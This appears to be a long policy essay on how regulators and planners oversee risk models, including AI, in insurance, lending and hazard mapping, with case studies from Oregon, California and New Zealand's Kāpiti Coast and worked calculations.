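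The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, published a model bulletin on AI in December 2023 that states can issue to their insurers. About half the states had done so by 2025. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written AI programme run by senior managers who answer to the board. The programme should cover testing for errors and bias. Contracts with suppliers should give the insurer the right to audit them and should require suppliers to cooperate with regulators. The bulletin explains how existing insurance law applies to AI, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate or require a particular test.

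That leaves a lot to the examiner. The NAIC has drafted a tool to help, with questions about how many AI systems an insurer has, who governs them, which could do the most harm and what data they use. It planned for a group of states to try the tool in 2026. NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024) lists separate questions for regulators to ask about a catastrophe model. Good questions help an examiner who knows little about machine learning, but she still needs to know enough to recognise a bad answer.

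The NAIC has also worked on a framework under which outside suppliers of data and models would register with regulators. At present, a state may have to question a supplier through the insurer that bought its product. An insurer can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't answer, but a small insurer has little bargaining power over a supplier that every large insurer already uses.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members regulate insurers around the world, published guidance on AI in July 2025. It advises supervisors to hold insurers responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy, and to check that each insurer has made particular managers responsible for them. In the roof case, the regulator would then have known whom to ask about the old photograph. The guidance isn't binding, and naming a manager helps little unless that manager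 can also stop the non-renewal notices.

### How banks validate their models

Bank regulators have worked on this problem for longer than insurance regulators. In influential guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks to keep a list of their models. They also asked banks to have people who hadn't built a model assess whether its design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. The same principles applied to models that banks bought. Even if a supplier hides its code, a bank can test the software on its own past loans.

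Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, so the bank expects 100 defaults, and 140 occur. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is

√(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 9.7,

and 140 is about four standard deviations too high. The bank should suspect the model, or a recession that hit many borrowers together.

Flood predictions are much harder to check in this way. Suppose a bank has mortgages on 2,000 houses along one river, and the houses would all flood together. If the chance of a flood is 1% a year, the bank has about a 95% chance of seeing none in five years. If the true chance is 2%, that probability is still about 90%, so five dry years give almost no evidence about which figure is right. A validator can check the terrain data and compare the model with others, but checking its predictions against actual losses would take too long.

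Validation takes staff time, and regulators have tried to limit the burden on small banks. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told community banks that its guidance didn't require them to validate their models every year. Validating less often is sensible for a simple model that rarely changes.

The 2011 approach mainly protects the bank's money. If a model wrongly refuses good borrowers, the bank records no losses on them, so the model can look excellent when the validator compares its predictions with losses. Fair-lending rules give the bank a reason to look at the people it refused.

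### Why bankers worry about examiners

Most American civil rights law relies on complaints. Federal agencies usually act on discrimination at work only after a worker files one. But a borrower who is refused a loan rarely knows how the bank treated anyone else, so she may have no reason to suspect discrimination. Financial regulators can instead send examiners to a bank regularly, whether or not they suspect it of anything. The examiners can tell the bank to fix any weaknesses they find and begin formal enforcement if it doesn't.

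For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about what regulatory oversight achieves. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a compliance team. These teams usually reviewed a model's inputs for obvious proxies for protected characteristics. For the riskiest models, many also tested for disparate impact, which occurs when a policy disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. If they found it, many looked for an alternative model that predicted nearly as well with a smaller gap between groups.

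Interviewees gave regulators most of the credit for getting companies to check their models. One said that "no one does this stuff out of the good and kindness of their heart". A lawyer at a lender said their team documented its search for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant regulatory examination than to prepare for a lawsuit. Another interviewee, who hadn't seen regular bias testing in insurance, thought insurers would do it only if somebody required it.

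The quality of lenders' fairness testing varied a great deal. Some lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that predicted well. More of them removed one input at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the gap between groups shrank, a method that several interviewees considered useless for complex AI. One lender counted a model as low-risk if its predictions matched each group's past default rates. Such a model could still refuse one group far more often than another, and a different lender might have failed it for that reason.

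A lender's model might approve 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. An alternative might approve 79% and 67%, a ratio of about 0.85, but with slightly lower accuracy (an AUC of 0.698 instead of 0.700). The compliance team can recommend the alternative, but executives decide whether to adopt it. Interviewees described modellers who treated far smaller drops in accuracy as unacceptable. Two interviewees found this inconsistent, and one pointed out that a lender may let an old model lose 2.5% or 5% of its performance before retraining it.

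Some lenders also stopped their modellers from seeing data on race, or even the results of the bias tests, because they feared that using the data would be discrimination. One engineer described having to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Black and colleagues disagree with the lenders' reading of the law, but regulators hadn't clearly approved the newer methods, so lenders felt safer using the older ones.

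These interviews are good evidence about why lenders test their models but weaker evidence that borrowers benefit, because the researchers didn't compare loans before and after examinations. The sample also left out small institutions and state regulators, and people who do compliance work have reasons to think their work matters. Still, many interviewees criticised their own employers, which makes their account more believable than a company's description of its own programme.

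The system also depends on regulators being willing to use it. Before President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability in April 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), one of the main fair-lending regulators, said in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistics. The CFPB removed disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act after Black and colleagues had finished their interviews.

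That doesn't settle what the Act itself prohibits, and Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read it to cover disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act also applies to mortgages, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under it in 2015. Lenders can therefore still be sued. But if the interviewees were right that examinations mattered more to them than lawsuits did, many lenders will probably test less now, even though the statutes are the same.

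### What to do about the supplier

According to Black and colleagues, fair-lending law covers lenders but not the companies that sell them credit scores. Insurance regulators face a similar problem because they license insurers but not the firms that grade roofs for them. The lawsuits against First Street use consumer law against a supplier, but only because First Street advertised to the public.

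A public model would give regulators something to compare with the supplier's model. Florida has paid a university to build one for hurricanes, and California has been working with Cal Poly Humboldt on one for wildfire, according to Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Moves Modeling Regulation Proposal Forward* (2024). If an insurer's model predicted $3,000 a year for the house on the ridge and the public one predicted $1,200, the regulator would know to ask why. Owners and researchers could rerun the public model with better data and report errors. The public model could also be wrong, and if every insurer had to use it, a single mistake would affect the whole state. It is therefore safer to use it as a comparison than as a replacement.

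Suppliers can reasonably keep a model's code and equations secret, because a detailed wildfire model is expensive to build and a competitor could copy published equations. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the results, though. An owner can learn that the model assumes his vents are old without seeing the equations, and a regulator can publish the model's error rates without revealing how it works.

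Independent testing could produce those results. Every January, each supplier would give the regulator its scores for every house in the state, and the regulator would keep them sealed. After a fire, the regulator would compare the scores with inspections of the houses that burned and those that survived. The supplier couldn't adjust its model with hindsight or choose which successes to announce. The results would also include homes rated high-risk that survived, which suppliers left out of their own counts after the January 2025 fires. Regulators would still learn little about how often fires start, because even a large state has few major fires in a decade.

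Regulators could learn about everyday errors sooner by collecting appeal records. If insurers change 300 of 1,000 appealed scores from one supplier but only 30 of 1,000 from another, the regulator has good reason to inspect the first supplier's data. The difference might also come from insurers that are more willing to correct mistakes, so the records should show what the owner disputed, what evidence they sent and who decided the appeal.

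SB 1301 requires California insurers to report to the regulator every year from April 2029. The regulator will publish only aggregated results, which may hide a problem at one supplier. A record of changes to an individual file would also help, but California has been reluctant to require one even for claims. Fire victims had complained that adjusters who had never visited their homes reduced their loss estimates. In September 2026 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have given homeowners the original estimate and every later revision, calling it unnecessary.

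Appeal records also leave out the scores that are too low, so a regulator would still have to inspect a random sample of houses to find those.

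## Who decides where people may build and live?

The town planner still has to decide about the field next to the house on the river bend, where a developer wants to build 40 houses. Suppose the council publishes its flood map, neighbours speak at a hearing, and elected councillors vote to allow the houses. A month later, an insurer runs its own flood simulation and, without any hearing, quotes $6,000 a year to insure each house.

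The insurer's quote affects who can live in the field as much as the vote does. Unlike a building ban, which keeps everybody out, a high premium keeps out only the people who can't afford it. A family that can spend $2,500 a month could borrow about $417,000 over thirty years at 6% interest, but only about $334,000 if $500 of that goes to insurance. A buyer with enough cash can move in without any insurance.

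Regulators review insurers' rates, and in California a large increase can lead to a public hearing. But that hearing is about what a company may charge, not whether people should live beside a particular river. Residents who dislike a public map can complain to the politicians who ordered it, and in Oregon they got the map repealed.

### Oregon's wildfire map

In 2021, Oregon's legislature passed Senate Bill 762, which ordered a wildfire map of the whole state. The map would determine which owners had to clear vegetation around their homes and which buildings had to meet stricter codes. The Oregon Department of Forestry and Oregon State University had until June 30, 2022 to produce it. According to Hood River County, they had less than a year to classify 1.8 million tax lots, the parcels on which owners pay property tax. Spending only five minutes on each lot would have taken 75 people a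 year.

The department released the map in June 2022 and wrote to owners of property in the "high" and "extreme" classes. The state had labelled nearly 80,000 structures high-risk, according to Flaccus (2022) in *Oregon's wildfire risk map emerges as new climate flashpoint*. By early August the department had received 750 appeals and more than 2,000 comments, according to OPB's *Swamped by public outcry, Oregon withdraws controversial wildfire risk map* (2022). The State Forester, Cal Mukumoto, withdrew the map and cancelled the notices on August 4. He said the deadline had left too little time for the local outreach that people "wanted, needed and deserved", according to Salem Reporter's *State forester rescinds wildfire risk map in response to public, political outcry* (2022).

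The second time, the department planned to send notices only after it had refined the map, shown communities a draft and revised it again (Oregon Department of Forestry's *State Forester Announces Next Steps For Statewide Wildfire Risk Map* (2022)). The revised map came out on January 7, 2025, the day the Palisades and Eaton fires started in Los Angeles County. Willamette Week's *Lawmakers and Gov. Tina Kotek Try to Control Damage From Fire Maps* (2025) reports that 106,000 households got notices of a "high hazard" classification and 644 people had appealed by mid-February.

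An owner could appeal a wildfire hazard designation by sending in a form, without needing a lawyer, and the state would later schedule a hearing before an administrative law judge (Baker County's *ODF Wildfire Hazard Map Appeal*). Deschutes County's commissioners voted 2–1 to appeal on behalf of all the county properties in the high hazard class (Deschutes County's *County Commissioners vote 2-1 to appeal State wildfire hazard map designations*).

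By then Governor Tina Kotek had paused further action on the map until the legislature decided what to do with it, according to Baumhardt (2025), in *Gov. Kotek, Legislature want to pause action on wildfire hazard map*. The state Senate voted unanimously for repeal in April, and the House voted 50 to 1 for it in June, Bend Source reports. Kotek signed the bill. The repeal also removed the rules attached to the map on building codes, clearing vegetation and what sellers must disclose, according to Nesteroff (2025), in *Oregon Repeals Statewide Wildfire Hazard Map and Mitigation Requirements*. State agencies will instead write model standards for clearing vegetation, and local governments can choose whether to adopt the building codes.

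### What went wrong in Oregon

Critics of Oregon's wildfire hazard map faulted its science, complaining that the state claimed to know the risk of each property although nobody had looked at each one (Bend Bulletin's *Oregon lawmakers repeal controversial wildfire hazard map*). The Democrats who led the repeal in the Senate agreed that the map misrepresented differences between individual properties (Oregon Senate Majority Office's *Broad-based Collaboration Will Replace Flawed Wildfire Maps to Protect Oregon Communities* (2025)). The criticism is reasonable because hazard maps are often less reliable for single houses than for whole areas. A more detailed local assessment was also possible. Ashland had collected more than 6,000 data points to assess every parcel, and its wildfire chief thought the state map was less comprehensive, according to InvestigateWest's *New state fire risks map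 leaves Oregon property owners with insurance concerns*.

Other complaints were that properties right next to each other had different risk classes, and in 2022 a department spokesman acknowledged "legitimate questions" about why (PIA Western Alliance). These differences don't show that the map was wrong, because any cut-off separates some neighbours whose hazards are nearly the same.

Some people also wanted credit for owners who had already made their buildings safer. The state called its first map a "risk" map and the revised one a "hazard" map. Hazard in the strict sense doesn't depend on the building, so a fire-resistant roof shouldn't change a property's class. A property with a very safe house could therefore be correctly classed as high hazard, but the owner or a buyer could easily read the notice as a judgement on the house.

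Poor notice clearly contributed to the first map's failure in 2022. It can't be the whole explanation, because the state then had two and a half years to consult people, and the revised map still failed.

Many owners feared that the map would raise their insurance premiums or lower the value of their property (OPB's *Oregon postpones final wildfire risk map and rules for one year* (2022)). Officials said they had designed it to inform owners, not to set insurance rates (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Wildfire Maps Underscore Risks and Costs of Climate Change* (2022)). In 2023 Oregon barred insurers from using the state's map to drop customers or raise premiums. Insurers could still use their own wildfire scores, however, and an owner who got a "high hazard" notice and then a non-renewal would understandably suspect that the two were related. With the repeal, owners got rid of the wildfire prediction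 that came with a right of appeal, but the insurers' private scores remained in place.

The state might not have been able to hear all the appeals anyway. If 5% of the 106,000 households had insisted on a hearing, one judge holding four hearings a day would have needed more than five years to get through all 5,300. The appeals also concerned the classification of a property, so they offered little to an owner who accepted that her land was dangerous but thought the building rules were too strict.

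The legislature's worst mistake was probably to attach so many rules to a single classification. An owner who might have accepted a warning about fire also faced rules about her garden, her building work and the sale of her house, and could avoid them only by contesting the classification. The state could have published the map as information, corrected it for a year or two, and only then attached duties to it. Nobody knows whether that would have satisfied the map's opponents. The repeal also puts other people at risk, because a burning house can ignite the one next door, and an owner who clears her own brush can't make her neighbour do the same.

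### Erosion lines on the Kāpiti Coast

A New Zealand court has considered how a public body should present an alarming prediction to home buyers. The case concerned coastal science, not AI, but a council faces the same question when it publishes a flood score produced by machine learning.

A house buyer in New Zealand can ask the local council for a land information memorandum (LIM), a report on what the council knows about the property. The report must cover potential erosion and flooding. In 2012 the coastal scientist Roger Shand finished a study of erosion along the Kāpiti Coast, north of Wellington. The district council then added maps to the LIMs of 1,800 properties. Lines on the maps showed how far inland the sea might reach in 50 and 100 years.

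*Adaptation to Sea-Level Rise* (Iorns and Watts, 2019) explains that the lines showed a "very worst-case scenario" and had no probability attached. The lines ran through Mike and Veronica Weir's property, although the shore there appeared to be gaining sand. The Weirs asked the High Court to order the council to remove the information.

In *Weir v Kapiti Coast District Council* (2013), Justice Joe Williams agreed with the council that it had to disclose the erosion prediction. He interpreted "potential" erosion to include any reasonable possibility, even a worst case. The council could rely on a study of the whole coast, because otherwise it would have to pay for a very expensive study of every site before warning anybody.

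But he found that the council had presented the prediction badly. The information had to be accurate and fair and must not mislead, and the council had to take particular care because the lines could seriously reduce the value of people's homes. He called the lines "starkly simplistic", according to Kāpiti Coast District Council's *Judge rules on Weir judicial review*. The maps left out important assumptions, and the text that came with them was too dense to make up for it. He suggested that the council:

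- write "very worst case scenario" along the 100-year line, with similar wording on the 50-year one
- shorten and sharpen the text
- mention that scientists couldn't predict where the coast would gain sand
- say that the lines were only a draft until the district's planning process had tested them.

The council said that it had already taken the lines off the LIMs and changed the wording by the time he ruled.

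It also appointed a panel of three coastal experts and a statistician to check the science. In *Coastal Erosion Hazard Assessment for the Kāpiti Coast*, Carley, Komar and colleagues (2014) concluded that the lines were not robust enough to go into the district plan, which controls building. One reason was that Shand's company had counted sea-level rise twice. It had measured how the shoreline moved in the past, when the sea was already rising, projected that trend forward, and then added the full effect of future sea-level rise.

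Suppose a beach has retreated by 0.3 metres a year, of which 0.1 metres was due to the rising sea, and that future sea-level rise will move the shore back by 25 metres over the next century:

Counted twice: 100 × 0.3 + 25 = 55 metres

Counted once: 100 × 0.2 + 25 = 45 metres

The mistake would put the line 10 metres too far inland, which could be enough to make it cross a house. But Carley and colleagues also found that the company hadn't properly accounted for extreme storms, which could have put the line too close to the sea. Their verdict therefore didn't mean that the houses were safe.

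The court and the panel answered different questions. A council may have to tell a buyer about an uncertain prediction, with its weaknesses clearly stated, even when it is too weak to justify a building ban. This is because the buyer can weigh a warning or commission her own study, but she can't ignore a ban. Oregon's map had to serve both for warning buyers and for limiting building.

In February 2025 a Kāpiti residents' group went to court to have its own report, by a retired university lecturer, included on LIMs as well. According to RNZ's *Battle over Kāpiti coastline heads to Wellington High Court* (2025), one report says the sea could flood kilometres of land along the coast, and the other says Kāpiti is safe. The council has since agreed to include the residents' report, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Coastal Ratepayers Union v. Kāpiti Coast District Council*. Telling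 buyers that experts disagree is fair, and the *Weir* judgment calls for it. But if a council simply attaches both reports, buyers may assume they are equally credible. Buyers also need to know who paid for each report and whether independent experts have reviewed it.

Since October 2025, national rules have required councils to include or link to certain hazard maps in LIMs and, in some circumstances, to write a plain-language summary (New Zealand Legislation, *Local Government (Natural Hazard Information in Land Information Memoranda) Regulations 2025*, 2025). Councils don't have to assess the risk to each property (Whangarei District Council, *New LIM updates from Government*).

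The law also protects councils from liability for hazard information shared in good faith, according to Simpson Grierson's *What new requirements mean in practice for both councils and customers*. Iorns and Watts had described how owners could previously sue a council for overstating a hazard, and buyers could sue it for understating one. The government argued that fear of being sued led councils to leave out clear explanations (Scoop's *Better Natural Hazard Information For Home Buyers*). The protection should make warnings easier to read, but an owner who loses money because of an honest mistake will find it harder to get compensation.

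### California's one-foot rule

California kept its wildfire rules for homeowners but weakened them. A 2020 state law required people in high-risk areas to remove vegetation and other combustible material within five feet of their homes, an area known as Zone Zero. Scientists say clearing it nearly doubles a home's chance of survival. Some homeowners objected for years to the cost and to how the bare strip looked.

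On August 19, 2026, California's Board of Forestry and Fire Protection approved rules that require only the first foot around a house to be free of combustible material (Woody, 2026, *California Adopts Weaker Home Protection Rules as Wildfires Grow*). Owners can keep some plants and grass in the next four feet, as well as properly trimmed trees, but they must replace wooden fences and gates within five feet of the house. The rules cover about 2 million homes.

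Around a 40-by-50-foot house, the five-foot strip covers 1,000 square feet and the one-foot strip covers 184. The estimate that clearing the strip nearly doubles a home's chance of survival applies to the full five feet, so the board can't claim the same benefit for its compromise.

A weaker rule could still protect more homes if more people follow it. Suppose the strict rule would raise a home's chance of surviving a fire by 20 percentage points but only 30% of owners would obey it, while the weaker rule would add 12 points and 70% would obey. The average gain would be 6 points under the strict rule and 8.4 under the weaker one. But Todd Lando, a battalion chief with a fire department near San Francisco, told the board that the weaker rules would be harder to enforce. An inspector can see at once whether a strip is bare, but under the weaker rules has to judge which plants are acceptable.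 If Lando is right, the weaker rules may not improve compliance much.

The compromise may also confuse owners about insurance. California's insurance rules tie a discount to a completely clear five-foot strip, so an owner who does everything the forestry board requires may still not qualify for it.

### How the sums can favour a wall for one street and a buyout for another

Where the danger is great enough, a government may consider protecting existing houses, or buying them and moving the residents elsewhere. Officials often compare the cost of each option with the damage it would prevent. The result depends heavily on what the property is worth, so the comparison is less neutral than it looks.

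Imagine two streets of 50 houses, each with a 10% annual chance of a flood that does damage equal to half the cost of rebuilding. The expected annual loss is then 5% of the rebuilding cost. If owners always rebuild, at a discount rate of 5% the losses have a present value equal to the full rebuilding cost. A wall would cost $10 million on either street:

| | Expensive street | Cheap street |
|---|---|---|
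| Cost to rebuild one house | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Price of one house with its land | $1,200,000 | $140,000 |
| Damage prevented, all 50 houses | $25 million | $7.5 million |
| Damage prevented per dollar spent on a wall | $2.50 | $0.75 |
| Damage prevented per dollar spent on buying the houses | $0.42 | $1.07 |

Two streets can have the same flood prediction and the same number of families, but different home prices. If the government funds every project that prevents more than a dollar of damage per dollar spent, it will build a wall to protect the street with expensive homes and buy out the families on the other.

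The usual defence is that public money is limited and should prevent as much damage as possible. That is a good reason to compare costs and benefits, but officials don't have to count only property. A $75,000 loss could ruin a family on the cheap street, while a family on the expensive street might recover from a $250,000 loss within a few years. Officials could also count the number of people protected, or give more weight to losses that are large compared with a family's income. They would still have to choose the weights, and they should publish them.

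Models of relocation can contain similar assumptions. In *Spatially interactive modeling of land change identifies location-specific adaptations*, Sanchez, Petrasova and colleagues (2023) simulated flooding and urban growth up to 2050 in three counties around Charleston, South Carolina. In their main scenario, 125 square kilometres of developed land would need protection by then, and residents would abandon another 11 square kilometres. On a further 31 square kilometres, residents could neither protect their homes nor leave. About three-quarters of those who moved would stay within the three counties.

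Managed retreat, meaning planned relocation away from flood zones, was the only scenario in which the area of developed land exposed to flooding was smaller than it is today. This result is useful for comparing policies, but it follows partly from the definition of retreat, which is the removal of houses from dangerous places. The estimate of 11 square kilometres is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 13.

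In their main scenario, Sanchez and colleagues also assumed, based on earlier research, that the least vulnerable residents would protect their homes while the most vulnerable would leave or get stuck. A planner can't cite the results as evidence that poorer families will move, because the researchers put that pattern into the model. They tested other patterns too, so she could ask which one fits her town.

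### When an owner agrees to leave

Buyouts usually depend on the owner's consent, but an owner may consent only because insurers have left the area. Suppose a woman's house is worth $300,000 before the last insurer leaves. Lenders won't finance a house without insurance, so only cash buyers remain, and they offer $120,000. The government offers $150,000, so she accepts.

She consented in the sense that she preferred this offer to her other options. But a similar house in a safer part of town costs $280,000, so the money won't buy her another home. The government can call the buyout voluntary, although she would not have accepted $150,000 if the insurer had stayed. No public body decided that she should leave, and she had no hearing where she could argue that the prediction was wrong.

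The government could offer her the earlier price of $300,000. Taxpayers might object to paying for a risk she had taken, and an investor who had bought the house next door for $120,000 would make $180,000 from the same offer. The government could prevent that windfall by paying the earlier price only to people who lived there before the insurers left, but taxpayers could still object to paying for the risk those people had taken.

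After the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, New Zealand's government offered insured owners in the worst-affected areas of Christchurch the full official value their property had before the earthquakes. It offered owners of uninsured houses half the official value of their land and nothing for the buildings. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not made the lower offers lawfully, partly because it had given too much weight to whether people were insured. An owner whose insurer has left has an even stronger argument for equal treatment, since she didn't choose to go without insurance.

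Her neighbours' decisions can also leave her with little choice. If 50 households share a road that costs $100,000 a year to maintain, each pays $2,000. If 40 accept buyouts, the other ten would each have to pay $10,000, or the council might stop maintaining the road. A government should tell residents which services it will keep, and for how long, before they decide. Iorns and Watts reported in 2019 that New Zealand councils didn't have to disclose intended policy changes on a Land Information Memorandum (LIM). A family could therefore buy a house behind a sea wall without learning that the council planned to abandon it.

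### AI tools in planning offices

Planners have begun to use AI for much more routine work than relocating a neighbourhood. In June 2025 the British government announced Extract, a tool built with Google's Gemini model that turns old planning documents and maps into digital data. A planner can check its output against the original page, and has a good chance of noticing if the software reads a floor height of 1.2 metres as 12.

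Other tools bring together data that planners would otherwise have to look for in many places. *Housing Potential Common Data Model and City Digital Twin* (Katsumi, Fox and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for Canadian data on zoning, transport, schools, floodplains and similar matters, and a pilot dashboard for Toronto that uses it. The data model supplies this information but doesn't assess whether a site is suitable for housing. Its users choose how to make that assessment.

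Even so, a planner needs to know where each figure came from. The project created synthetic data to stand in for real records on items such as water, sewer and school capacity. That is a sensible way to demonstrate software, but a planner who mistook an invented sewer capacity for a real one could approve houses that the sewer can't serve.

Software can also influence a decision without recommending one. Suppose 300 people write to the council about the field by the river, and a language model's summary correctly reports that most of them are worried about traffic. If the summary leaves out the one letter with a photograph of the field under a metre of water, the councillors may miss the most important evidence. Somebody should therefore also search the letters for facts about the site.

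A tool that recommends approval or refusal needs a much stronger justification. A tool trained on past planning decisions learns what councils approved, which may differ from what was safe. A council that allowed nearly every riverside house during twenty dry years would get a tool that recommends allowing more of them. Testing it against the council's own past decisions would make it look very accurate.

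### Following a model or departing from it

In England, a council that refuses planning permission must state its full reasons, and the applicant can appeal to a planning inspector. "The model gave a high score" would be a poor reason, because it doesn't explain why the council trusted the model or why that score justified refusal.

Suppose the town by the river bend forbids new houses where the annual chance of flooding is above 1%, and the council's model gives 0.8% for the field. If the planner follows the model, she should be able to explain why it is detailed enough for one field. Waikato Regional Council in New Zealand labels its hazard data by scale and warns that some of it is useful for planning but not for decisions about a single property. The planner should also know what the model leaves out and whether that could change the answer.

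In this case, the model assumes that a culvert under the road is clear. Maintenance records show that debris blocks it about 30% of the time, and an engineer estimates that the chance of flooding would be 3% a year if it were always blocked. The planner can combine the figures:

0.7 × 0.8% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.46%.

She now has a good reason to depart from the model and refuse permission. Other people can check the maintenance records and the engineer's estimate. She would also have to accept the same kind of evidence from a developer trying to show that a site is safer than the model predicted. Neither a general feeling that the field looks wet nor a large number of complaints about the map would meet that standard.

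The councillors may still want the houses because the town badly needs them. They could change the 1% limit or make an exception, if the law allows it. But they should say openly that they are accepting a 1.46% chance of flooding in exchange for 40 homes. If they go back to the 0.8% figure because it is more convenient, future residents won't know what risk the council accepted on their behalf.

The planner's calculation also shows the developer what to change. If a screen keeps debris out and reduces blockages to 5% of the time, the chance of flooding falls to

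0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 3% = 0.91%,

which is within the limit. Before the planner recommends approval, she has to settle who will clean the screen, and who will pay for it, for as long as people live in the houses.
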